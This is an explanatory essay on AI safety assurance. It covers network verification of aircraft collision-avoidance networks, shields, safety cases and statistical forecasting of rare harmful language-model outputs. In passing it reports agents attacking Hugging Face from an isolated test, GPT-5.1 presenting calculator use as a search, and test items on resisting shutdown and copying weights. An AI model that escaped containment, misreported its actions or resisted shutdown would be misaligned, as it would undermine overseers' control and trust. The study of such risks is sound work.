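In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested how much detail one has to give up. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks exactly. They succeeded for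 240 of the 256 possible rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. The researchers grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state and is easy to predict.

However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, and they call the predictable description they found for it trivial. Rule 110 never generates the pattern 01010, so if a block of five cells counts as 1 only when it matches that pattern, every block is 0 after the start, whatever the individual cells do.

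Many useful certificates have the same form as this fact about rule 110, namely that a forbidden pattern never appears. Five neighbouring cells depend on only seven cells one step earlier, so the fact can be proved by checking 128 cases, without predicting any later state of the automaton.

This should reassure designers only a little. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search for any grouping that worked, whereas a designer needs to predict a particular feature, such as whether anyone gets hurt. Israeli and Goldenfeld also don't know whether no grouping works for the 16 remaining rules or whether finding one would just take more computing than they had.

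### Verification on a small network

Verifying a network means showing that every allowed input leads to an acceptable output without trying the inputs one by one. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Many networks consist largely of weighted sums followed by ReLUs. Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.

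The quickest approach is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1, as does ReLU(b − a). Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2. This *interval bound* is correct and would be enough if the requirement were y ≤ 2, but it can't establish y ≤ 1 because it treats the two units as independent. They can't both output 1, since a would have to be greater than b and b greater than a.

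We can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If a ≥ b, the first unit outputs a − b and the second outputs 0, so y = a − b ≤ 1.
- If a < b, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs b − a, so y = b − a ≤ 1.

One of the cases always applies, so y ≤ 1 for every allowed input. The true maximum is 1, which the network reaches at a = 1, b = 0.

If each ReLU is fixed as either on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its maximum. But in a larger network the ReLUs' effects combine in later layers, so n ReLUs that could each be on or off may need 2ⁿ separate cases. Ten may need 1,024 cases, and 300 may need about 10⁹⁰.

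A better bound sometimes makes splitting unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, which is the straight line joining the function's values at the two ends. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here a and b cancel out. They couldn't in the interval calculation because it kept only each unit's range and lost the connection between the units. Many current verification tools first calculate bounds like these, then split only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

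### The aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that you can quickly check whether a given input violates the property, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such an input, or rules one out, for every network. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result is about the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify.

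Katz and colleagues tried their method, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had replaced an earlier version's two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance and angle to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these did not cover the situations that fell between them.

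Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and at first allows values that don't fit the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. If a ReLU needs correcting five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with that unit on and one with it off. Values that satisfy all the constraints give an input that breaks the property. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds.

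These are some of the properties they checked:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
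| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The first row took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical worst case. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often determined the settings of all the others. They also tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simpler questions, with four hours allowed for each. Reluplex answered all eight, while none of the other solvers answered more than three.

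They also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advice. For one of five starting points, they proved that changing each input by up to 0.025 could not change the advice, but they found a change within 0.05 that did. Proofs took much longer when they covered larger changes. For another starting point, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

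A network with 300 ReLUs is very small by today's standards. Tools that use straight-line bounds can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to prove that slight changes to a particular picture won't alter its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type that KataGo uses. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and the questions people ask about them are much harder to write down than a limit on a score.

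### What a certificate leaves out

Before a property can be proved, someone has to write it down, and they may get it wrong. Reluplex found that 35 aircraft networks violated one property because they could score "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder. This looked like a serious fault, but the problem lay more in the property than in the networks. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so if that was a turn, they may prefer another turn even when the intruder is far away.

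Proofs that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer avoid part of this difficulty, because nobody has to define the right answer. Such a proof can therefore hold even when the answer is wrong. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cyclist as a tree, a proof may show that it will still do so when the lighting changes slightly.

A designer would most like to prove that the system causes no harm, but "causes no harm" is not a condition on a network's inputs and outputs. For the warehouse robot, "the wheel speed is zero" is such a condition, because the wheel speed is an output. Whether the robot hurts anyone also depends on where people are standing and how slippery the floor is. The gap between output and harm is wider for a language model, because the same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and harm someone else. Even the aircraft proofs show only which advice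 the networks give, not whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. Katz and colleagues expected engineers to deal with the violation in the table's last row by retraining the network. Any proofs about the old network would then have to be redone, since retraining can change behaviour that was correct.

Finally, the calculation may contain errors. The mathematics usually assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and rounding may cause a network to break a rule slightly. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked every few thousand steps that the accumulated error was still small. Katz and colleagues suggested that a later version could write out its proofs so that a separate program could check them.

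### Shielding

A designer who can't prove that a policy always behaves well may still be able to block its unsafe actions with a *shield*, a separate program that sits between the policy and the machine. The shield lets each action the policy proposes through or replaces it with a safe one. A chess program that chooses only among legal moves works in much the same way.

The shield has to keep the warehouse robot in situations from which it can still stop, because blocking only the action that would cause the accident may be too late. If the robot is travelling at 1 metre per second and needs half a metre to stop, it will hit a crate if the shield intervenes only when the robot is about to touch it.

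To work out which situations those are, a designer starts with the set W₀ of all states in which nothing has yet gone wrong, and removes states step by step:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action is certain to lead from s to a state in Wₖ}

The first round removes states in which every action risks an immediate accident. Each later round removes states in which every action risks leading to a state already removed, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form a set W. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in W. By construction, every state in W has at least one such action, so a robot that starts in W can stay there indefinitely.

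Suppose the robot is 0.7 metres from the crate, and the shield checks it every tenth of a second. If the policy proposes to continue at full speed, the robot will be 0.6 metres away at the next check, which is still enough room to stop, so the shield allows it. At that check, continuing at full speed would leave exactly half a metre, and the shield allows that too. At the following check, it would leave only 0.4 metres, so the shield applies the brakes.

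This argument holds for any policy. The designer can retrain the policy, replace it or let it act at random, and the robot still won't hit the crate. So the guarantee doesn't require anyone to predict what the policy will do or to verify its weights.

But the guarantee depends on the designer's description of the robot and its surroundings. If the floor is wet, half a metre may not be enough for the robot to stop. The shield also prevents only the accidents that its rules cover. If the robot trains with the shield in place, it may learn to drive at crates and rely on the shield to brake, so removing the shield later would be dangerous.

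Developers apply a looser version of the same idea to AI agents that use computers by restricting what the agents can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training its most capable models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, because the company can't yet rely on the models being aligned. Nobody has proved that these layers will contain the models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from inside a test that was supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI cites the incident as a reason not to rely on isolation alone.

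### Guaranteed safe AI

More ambitiously, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving limits on the harm an AI system can cause. It calls for systems with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of a collision per hour of flight.

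Supporters of such proofs argue that testing can miss failures. People used KataGo for years without noticing that it would lose to the ring attack, and a proof covering every position in some range would have had to account for the positions an attacker looks for. Supporters also point out that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. People could let a powerful AI system they don't trust design a controller and write the proof, and they would need to trust only the world model, the specification and the small program that checks the proof.

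The aircraft networks show how this might work. Katz and colleagues mention earlier research on a related controller, still a lookup table, in which researchers searched for regions where collisions could not occur. They suggest combining that approach with their method to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. The world model would be the equations for two aircraft in flight, and the specification would be a minimum distance between them.

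Critics reply that few problems are so easy to model. A proof is only as good as the world model it relies on, and the model for a general-purpose assistant would have to include people, institutions and other software. Supporters can answer that the model may be deliberately pessimistic, because it only has to include everything that could happen, without predicting what will. Engineers can do this for aircraft by allowing for the worst turn that an intruding aircraft could physically make, but the approach works badly for an assistant, because allowing for the worst thing any reader might do with a paragraph would rule out almost everything the assistant could write.

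Writing the specification is no easier. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that safety and security are notoriously difficult to test or measure precisely, even for ordinary software. He concluded that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this isn't good enough when human survival is at stake. He chose the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, where a proof about one version would not automatically cover the next. His argument is much weaker against a plan to certify fixed systems for limited jobs, such as controlling trains or part of a power grid.

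In the same paper, Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, who distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that something has been mathematically proved impossible from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". The objections to guaranteed safe AI are of the second kind. No theorem rules out an adequate world model for a general-purpose assistant, but nobody has explained convincingly how to build one, and verification has so far advanced much more slowly than the systems it would have to cover.

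### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries rarely wait for a complete proof. The operator of a nuclear reactor, for example, may have to present a *safety case* before starting it up. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should likewise be able to explain why they think the risk from their systems is acceptable.

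Someone might make a safety case that the warehouse robot is safe to run at night in a locked building. The argument could be that the shield stops the robot before it hits anything the sensor detects, that the sensor rarely misses anything, that the door lock keeps people out, and that an alarm alerts the guard if the lock fails. A proof supports the claim about the shield, while the others rest on tests, inspections and judgement.

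A valid proof guarantees its conclusion if its assumptions are true. A safety case can be well argued from sound evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. If it depends on four claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. However, a safety case can address harm directly, which a certificate about inputs and outputs can't.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI described it as an aspiration that these documents would amount to safety cases, and admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This difficulty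 is serious because evidence about one model may not carry over to a more capable successor.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, to judge whether the argument in each safety case is good enough. Each of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and for the handling of any incident, and this would affect their performance reviews. The veto would let a single doubtful reviewer stop a run, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model.

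The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines apply only to training with reinforcement learning, and don't cover a model's use inside or outside the company. The guidelines also recommend that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further work. Test recognition matters because a model that behaved well only in tests, as Ofria's digital organisms did, would produce results that strongly supported a mistaken safety case.

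In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. Feakins and colleagues find significant limitations in existing research on safety cases for alignment, so it is too early to assume that an AI company's safety case meets the standard of the industries that developed the method. Whether it does will depend largely on the evidence for the claims that nobody can prove. Someone still has to find out how often the robot's sensor misses an obstacle, and if that happens only once in a hundred thousand trips, a few nights of testing will probably not reveal it.

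## Estimating how often a rare behaviour will occur

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 test trips and its sensor never misses an obstacle. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the sensor misses an obstacle on a fraction p of trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of 1,000 trips without a miss is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 0.3%, because at any higher rate, more than 95% of 1,000-trip tests would include at least one miss. More generally, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure.

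That limit is weak for anything people use a lot, since it still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower it to one in a hundred thousand, the robot would need 300,000 trips without a failure, or more than sixteen years at 50 trips a night.

The rule also assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the robot will meet in service. A thousand trips past the same crate are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The limit doesn't hold against an opponent who picks the conditions, as KataGo's attackers did.

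### Elicitation probability

Developers of language models have the same problem with much larger numbers, because they typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release a model that answers billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed getting more information out of each test query. A tester usually asks once and records whether the answer was harmful. But a language model samples its answers, so the same query may draw a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. The *elicitation probability* of a query x is the chance that one sampled answer o shows a given behaviour:

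p(x) = P[B(o) = 1]

B is a check that returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Two queries that have produced only refusals so far might have elicitation probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹², and a developer should worry much more about the first.

Collecting only one answer per question can miss harmful answers that appear when a model is sampled repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most likely word fragment at every step, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

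Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the questions at least once by mistake. Its error rate seems to be lower than that, since it flagged only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B, but some of the increase may still be due to error.

Sampling 10,000 answers per question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, drew k answers from this version, and corrected for the change:

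estimate of p(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ [P(oᵢ) / Q(oᵢ)] B(oᵢ)

P(oᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer oᵢ, and Q(oᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it. If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the original to give some harmful answer, each time it gives that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

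### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that a model will meet in deployment, after testing it on far fewer. They first convert each query's probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and every score corresponds to a probability below 1. This is useful when extrapolating a line far beyond the data, because a line fitted to log p can give probabilities above 1.

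They then look at how quickly high scores become rare. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. They assume that, among the highest scores, every extra unit of score reduces this fraction by the same factor, which means that

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n. Substituting 1/n for S and solving gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The top score therefore grows linearly with log n, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to it.

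The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws come from. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail with very nearly the shape assumed here. This result doesn't determine which of the three applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues offer only an intuition for choosing the Gumbel, based on how regularly a language model's errors shrink during training, so the choice has to be tested against data.

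Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The query that marks the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the one that marks the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so ten times as many queries added 0.41 to the score. The forecast keeps adding 0.41:

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
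| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |

In testing, the worst query drew a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that draws a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. A straight line through log p would have reached 100% at 100,000 queries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores rather than to two.

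### How well the forecasts did

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues used a Claude model to write 100,000 queries that tried to draw out a piece of harmful information. The model had been fine-tuned to be helpful without the usual refusals. They split the queries at random into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and used the test sets to forecast the worst query in each deployment set. They did this for two Claude models and their base models. In most of the experiments, p was the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the information, not counting other wordings. They chose this measure because it can be computed exactly from a single run of the model.

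The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average gap between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. Forecasting 10⁻⁹ when the truth is 10⁻⁶ is an error of three orders of magnitude, but it would rarely change a decision about a single query.

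Small probabilities do matter when there are many of them. The chance that at least one of n queries draws the behaviour, with one answer sampled for each, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have p = 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Someone who keeps trying new queries can therefore expect to succeed eventually, even if no single query works reliably. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

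In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term, which is closer to what a developer cares about. In cases where no test query produced the term more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. This hit rate doesn't count false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicted trouble would score 100%.

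Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that no user had requested. Companies that build on a language model give it a *system prompt*, a standing instruction such as "you are a patient assistant for a legal firm", and an unlucky choice of prompt might make the model act badly. They generated about 100,000 system prompts and combined them with multiple-choice questions, 41 about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying its own weights or important information elsewhere. In one question, the model must say whether it would resist or accept a temporary shutdown for updates. Here p is the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks the bad option under a given system prompt.

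For single questions, the method's forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Many of those cases were easy because some test prompt had already pushed the probability above one half. Where none had, the method had only a small advantage, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18. On trait measures that each combined a random set of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The method was much better at forecasting how common bad system prompts would be, with an error of about a factor of 11, against more than 10,000 for the baseline. These results come from short synthetic questions, and a model that picks "resist the shutdown" from two options may not resist shutdown when doing real work.

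### When the test set lacks the worst kind of query

Jones and colleagues always drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast can still be wrong. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. If those rare prompts are of a different kind from the rest, a line fitted to the test scores describes only ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. The forecast can also be wrong because the tail isn't straight. It is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare faster.

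Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of another 2,050, and the result was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked that example to illustrate a large error, but it involved extrapolating to a set only eight times larger.

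This result is hard to reconcile with the 34% underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that their queries for each topic all came from one model following one instruction, so they were more alike than real people's queries. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random noise tends to raise this kind of forecast. When the tail is straight, the method therefore usually overestimates how often the behaviour will occur, but a developer can't tell from the test scores alone whether a rare and worse kind of prompt is missing.

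Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, instead of changing the forecaster, to reduce the forecast's error. The training repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In a game where a small model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the model also became much less likely to leak. But the forecast can also improve because the model gets worse. In an early run that lacked a safeguard against this, the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They tested only on kinds of prompt included in the training, so the problem of kinds that nobody has collected remains.

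### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a model outputs one particular token (a word or word fragment) when its inputs are generated at random by a precisely specified procedure. The model always output its most likely next token, so only the input was random. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they knew from running the models on about four billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, direct sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero, which doesn't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

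The paper compares two approaches. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target token likely, then weights them to account for how rarely the recipe produces them. The second records the model's final internal activity on n random inputs and splits each record into two parts, one of which pushes towards the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, treating them as independent. This gives n² artificial records, or about four billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these records that would produce the token, so this approach doesn't need to find an input that produces it.

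Importance sampling did better, but both approaches beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach, which doesn't search for rare inputs, because some of these inputs may be impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Anyone who knows how the hash works can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

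These experiments are far removed from the behaviours that worry developers. The models had between one and four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the output was a single token, which a developer could block. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, still worked with small models and single tokens. They criticise the earlier comparison because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. They also found that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalised. Their own method usually did better when both were penalised equally, but recombining internal activity could do better when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tends to overestimate.

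Their method replaces one very rare event with several fairly common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁹, for instance, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the same idea to full-sized chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. One behaviour they studied was giving far too long an answer. Suppose they start with random prompts and keep the tenth that draw the longest answers. They make small variations on those prompts, discard any variation whose answer is shorter than the cut-off, and again keep the top tenth. After three rounds, which may take only a few hundred queries, the remaining prompts represent the most extreme one in a thousand.

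Eshra and colleagues make their "random prompts" by turning random numbers into strings of tokens using the vocabulary of another language model. People would not type these prompts, and using a different model to make them changes the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. The figures can still show which of two models has the worse tail on the same prompts.

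### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by building them from past conversations, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The developer removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off just before a reply, and has the new model write that reply instead. The developer then checks these replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, and can compare the forecast with what happens after release.

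*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's deployment simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose rates in actual use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate. A second-hand summary, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), gives a median error in the rates of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors of about a factor of ten. With the median error, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15.

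Models also reason about being tested roughly as often in these simulations as in real use, which isn't true of traditional evaluations. This removes one reason for a model to behave differently in the test.

The rule of three still applies to this method. According to the same summary, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, spread over several models. Even if one model had replied to all of them without a failure, the upper limit would be about 2.3 failures per million replies, or 2,300 in a billion. Old conversations may also be a poor guide to new ones, because people ask a more capable model for different things. Tasks where the model uses tools are the hardest to replay, since the developer may have to reconstruct the files and websites as they were then. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the private conversations needed for such forecasts. These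 evaluators can start from public collections such as WildChat, but the people who contribute to those may not be typical users.

### Predicting success case by case

A rate describes a whole range of cases, but a user usually wants to know about one. The second model that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes is meant to forecast individual cases, so the warehouse manager could consult it before each night's work. It predicts which cases will probably go well, whereas a certificate tries to show that all of them will. Consulting it also differs from asking a system how confident it is, because a separate predictor can answer before the system runs and can work for systems that report no confidence.

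Suppose a chatbot would get 100 of 1,000 requests wrong. A predictor flags 150 requests as risky, including 80 of those 100, and a person handles the flagged requests instead. The same chatbot now makes 20 mistakes in 850 answers, which lowers its error rate from 10% to 2.4%. The person also handles 70 requests that the chatbot would have got right. The paper suggests similar uses for content moderation, where the predictor blocks prompts that would probably draw an unsafe answer, and for choosing the cheapest language model that is likely to get a given job right.

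The paper argues that developers should sometimes accept worse performance to gain predictability. If one self-driving car fails on 10% of trips at random and another fails on 15%, but only in fog, the second car is better because its passengers can stay home when it is foggy.

Recent evidence suggests that a language model's chance of failing often depends heavily on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways without changing the meaning. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for one of the rewordings it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, and the higher one is the worst of 25, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A predictor that used only a question's topic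 would give both versions the same forecast.

Forecasts for whole groups of questions were more accurate. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 30% of the reworded questions and used the results to closely predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question would usually have ended up in both groups.

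### Naming the behaviour first

Like the forecasts made from training data, nearly all of these estimates require someone to name the behaviour first. Jones and colleagues needed a sentence or a key term, Wu and Hilton needed a token, and a predictor of success needs a definition of success. A broader definition, such as "any harmful answer", helps if the judge recognises the harm, but not if each answer looks innocent on its own.

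Replaying conversations is a partial exception, because an auditor can read the new model's replies without a list of things to look for. According to the second-hand summary of OpenAI's study, GPT-5.1 showed a behaviour OpenAI called "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI concluded that automated auditing of the replies would have caught it before release, although probably no one would have put it on a list of behaviours to count.

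## Judging what a system is trying to do

A designer who can't name every bad behaviour in advance might instead check what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that this is the only kind of assurance anyone could give for a sufficiently general system.

### The toaster and the aeroplane

Their argument starts with a toaster. Its designer imagines how a slice of bread will react to the heating element and builds the toaster accordingly. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, not in the toaster. If someone puts a cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire, because the designer never imagined that situation. Nuclear reactor designers work in the same way but imagine more situations, including failing valves, failing computers and an overheating core, and make sure that none of them leads to a catastrophe.

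This method stops working when a system has to act in thousands of different contexts. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A general AI system will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users have imagined, so nobody can list them and check its behaviour in each.
2. In those situations, no simple rule about the actions themselves separates good ones from bad. The designer can specify good behaviour only by its consequences, as in "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans".
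3. A system can meet that specification only if it works out the consequences of its own actions, which a toaster can't do.
4. The designer therefore has to verify what the system is trying to do, because she can't verify what it will do in every situation.

To support the second step, Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that people do millions of different things to feed themselves. No compact description of the actions covers them all, although they all have the same result.

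Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designer to an engineer who has no idea how her aeroplane will fly, whether by flapping its wings or by inflating itself with helium, but who assures everyone that the design is very safe. They admit that this would be awkward for public relations. They also insist that the assurance is worthless unless it comes from a procedure that declares a system safe only if it really is.

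### How well the argument holds up

Nobody can list every situation a general assistant will meet, so the first premise holds. But designers can guarantee some things about situations they haven't listed. A certificate covers every input in a range, and the warehouse robot's shield works whatever action the policy outputs. Designers can also limit which situations arise, for instance by keeping the robot in a locked building.

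The second premise is true of harm in general but not of every particular harm. A designer can enforce the rule "never send money without a person's approval" without knowing what the system is trying to do, because the rule is about the action itself. It also applies to payments that nobody has imagined. Rules like this don't make a system harmless, though, because a system that can't send money may still persuade someone else to send it.

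As for the third premise, a device can have good consequences without foreseeing any. A toaster with a thermal cut-out may switch off before the cloth burns, and a trained policy may have harmless habits that training happened to reinforce. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could reply that the cut-out works only because a designer foresaw overheating, and that habits from training can fail in new situations, as the CoinRun agent's habit of running right did. That reply seems correct if the premise is about reliably behaving well in new situations. Foresight also adds a risk, because a system that can work out which actions avoid harm can also work out which ones cause it.

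The conclusion follows from these premises only if the system has an aim, an auditor can find out what it is, and a good aim is enough.

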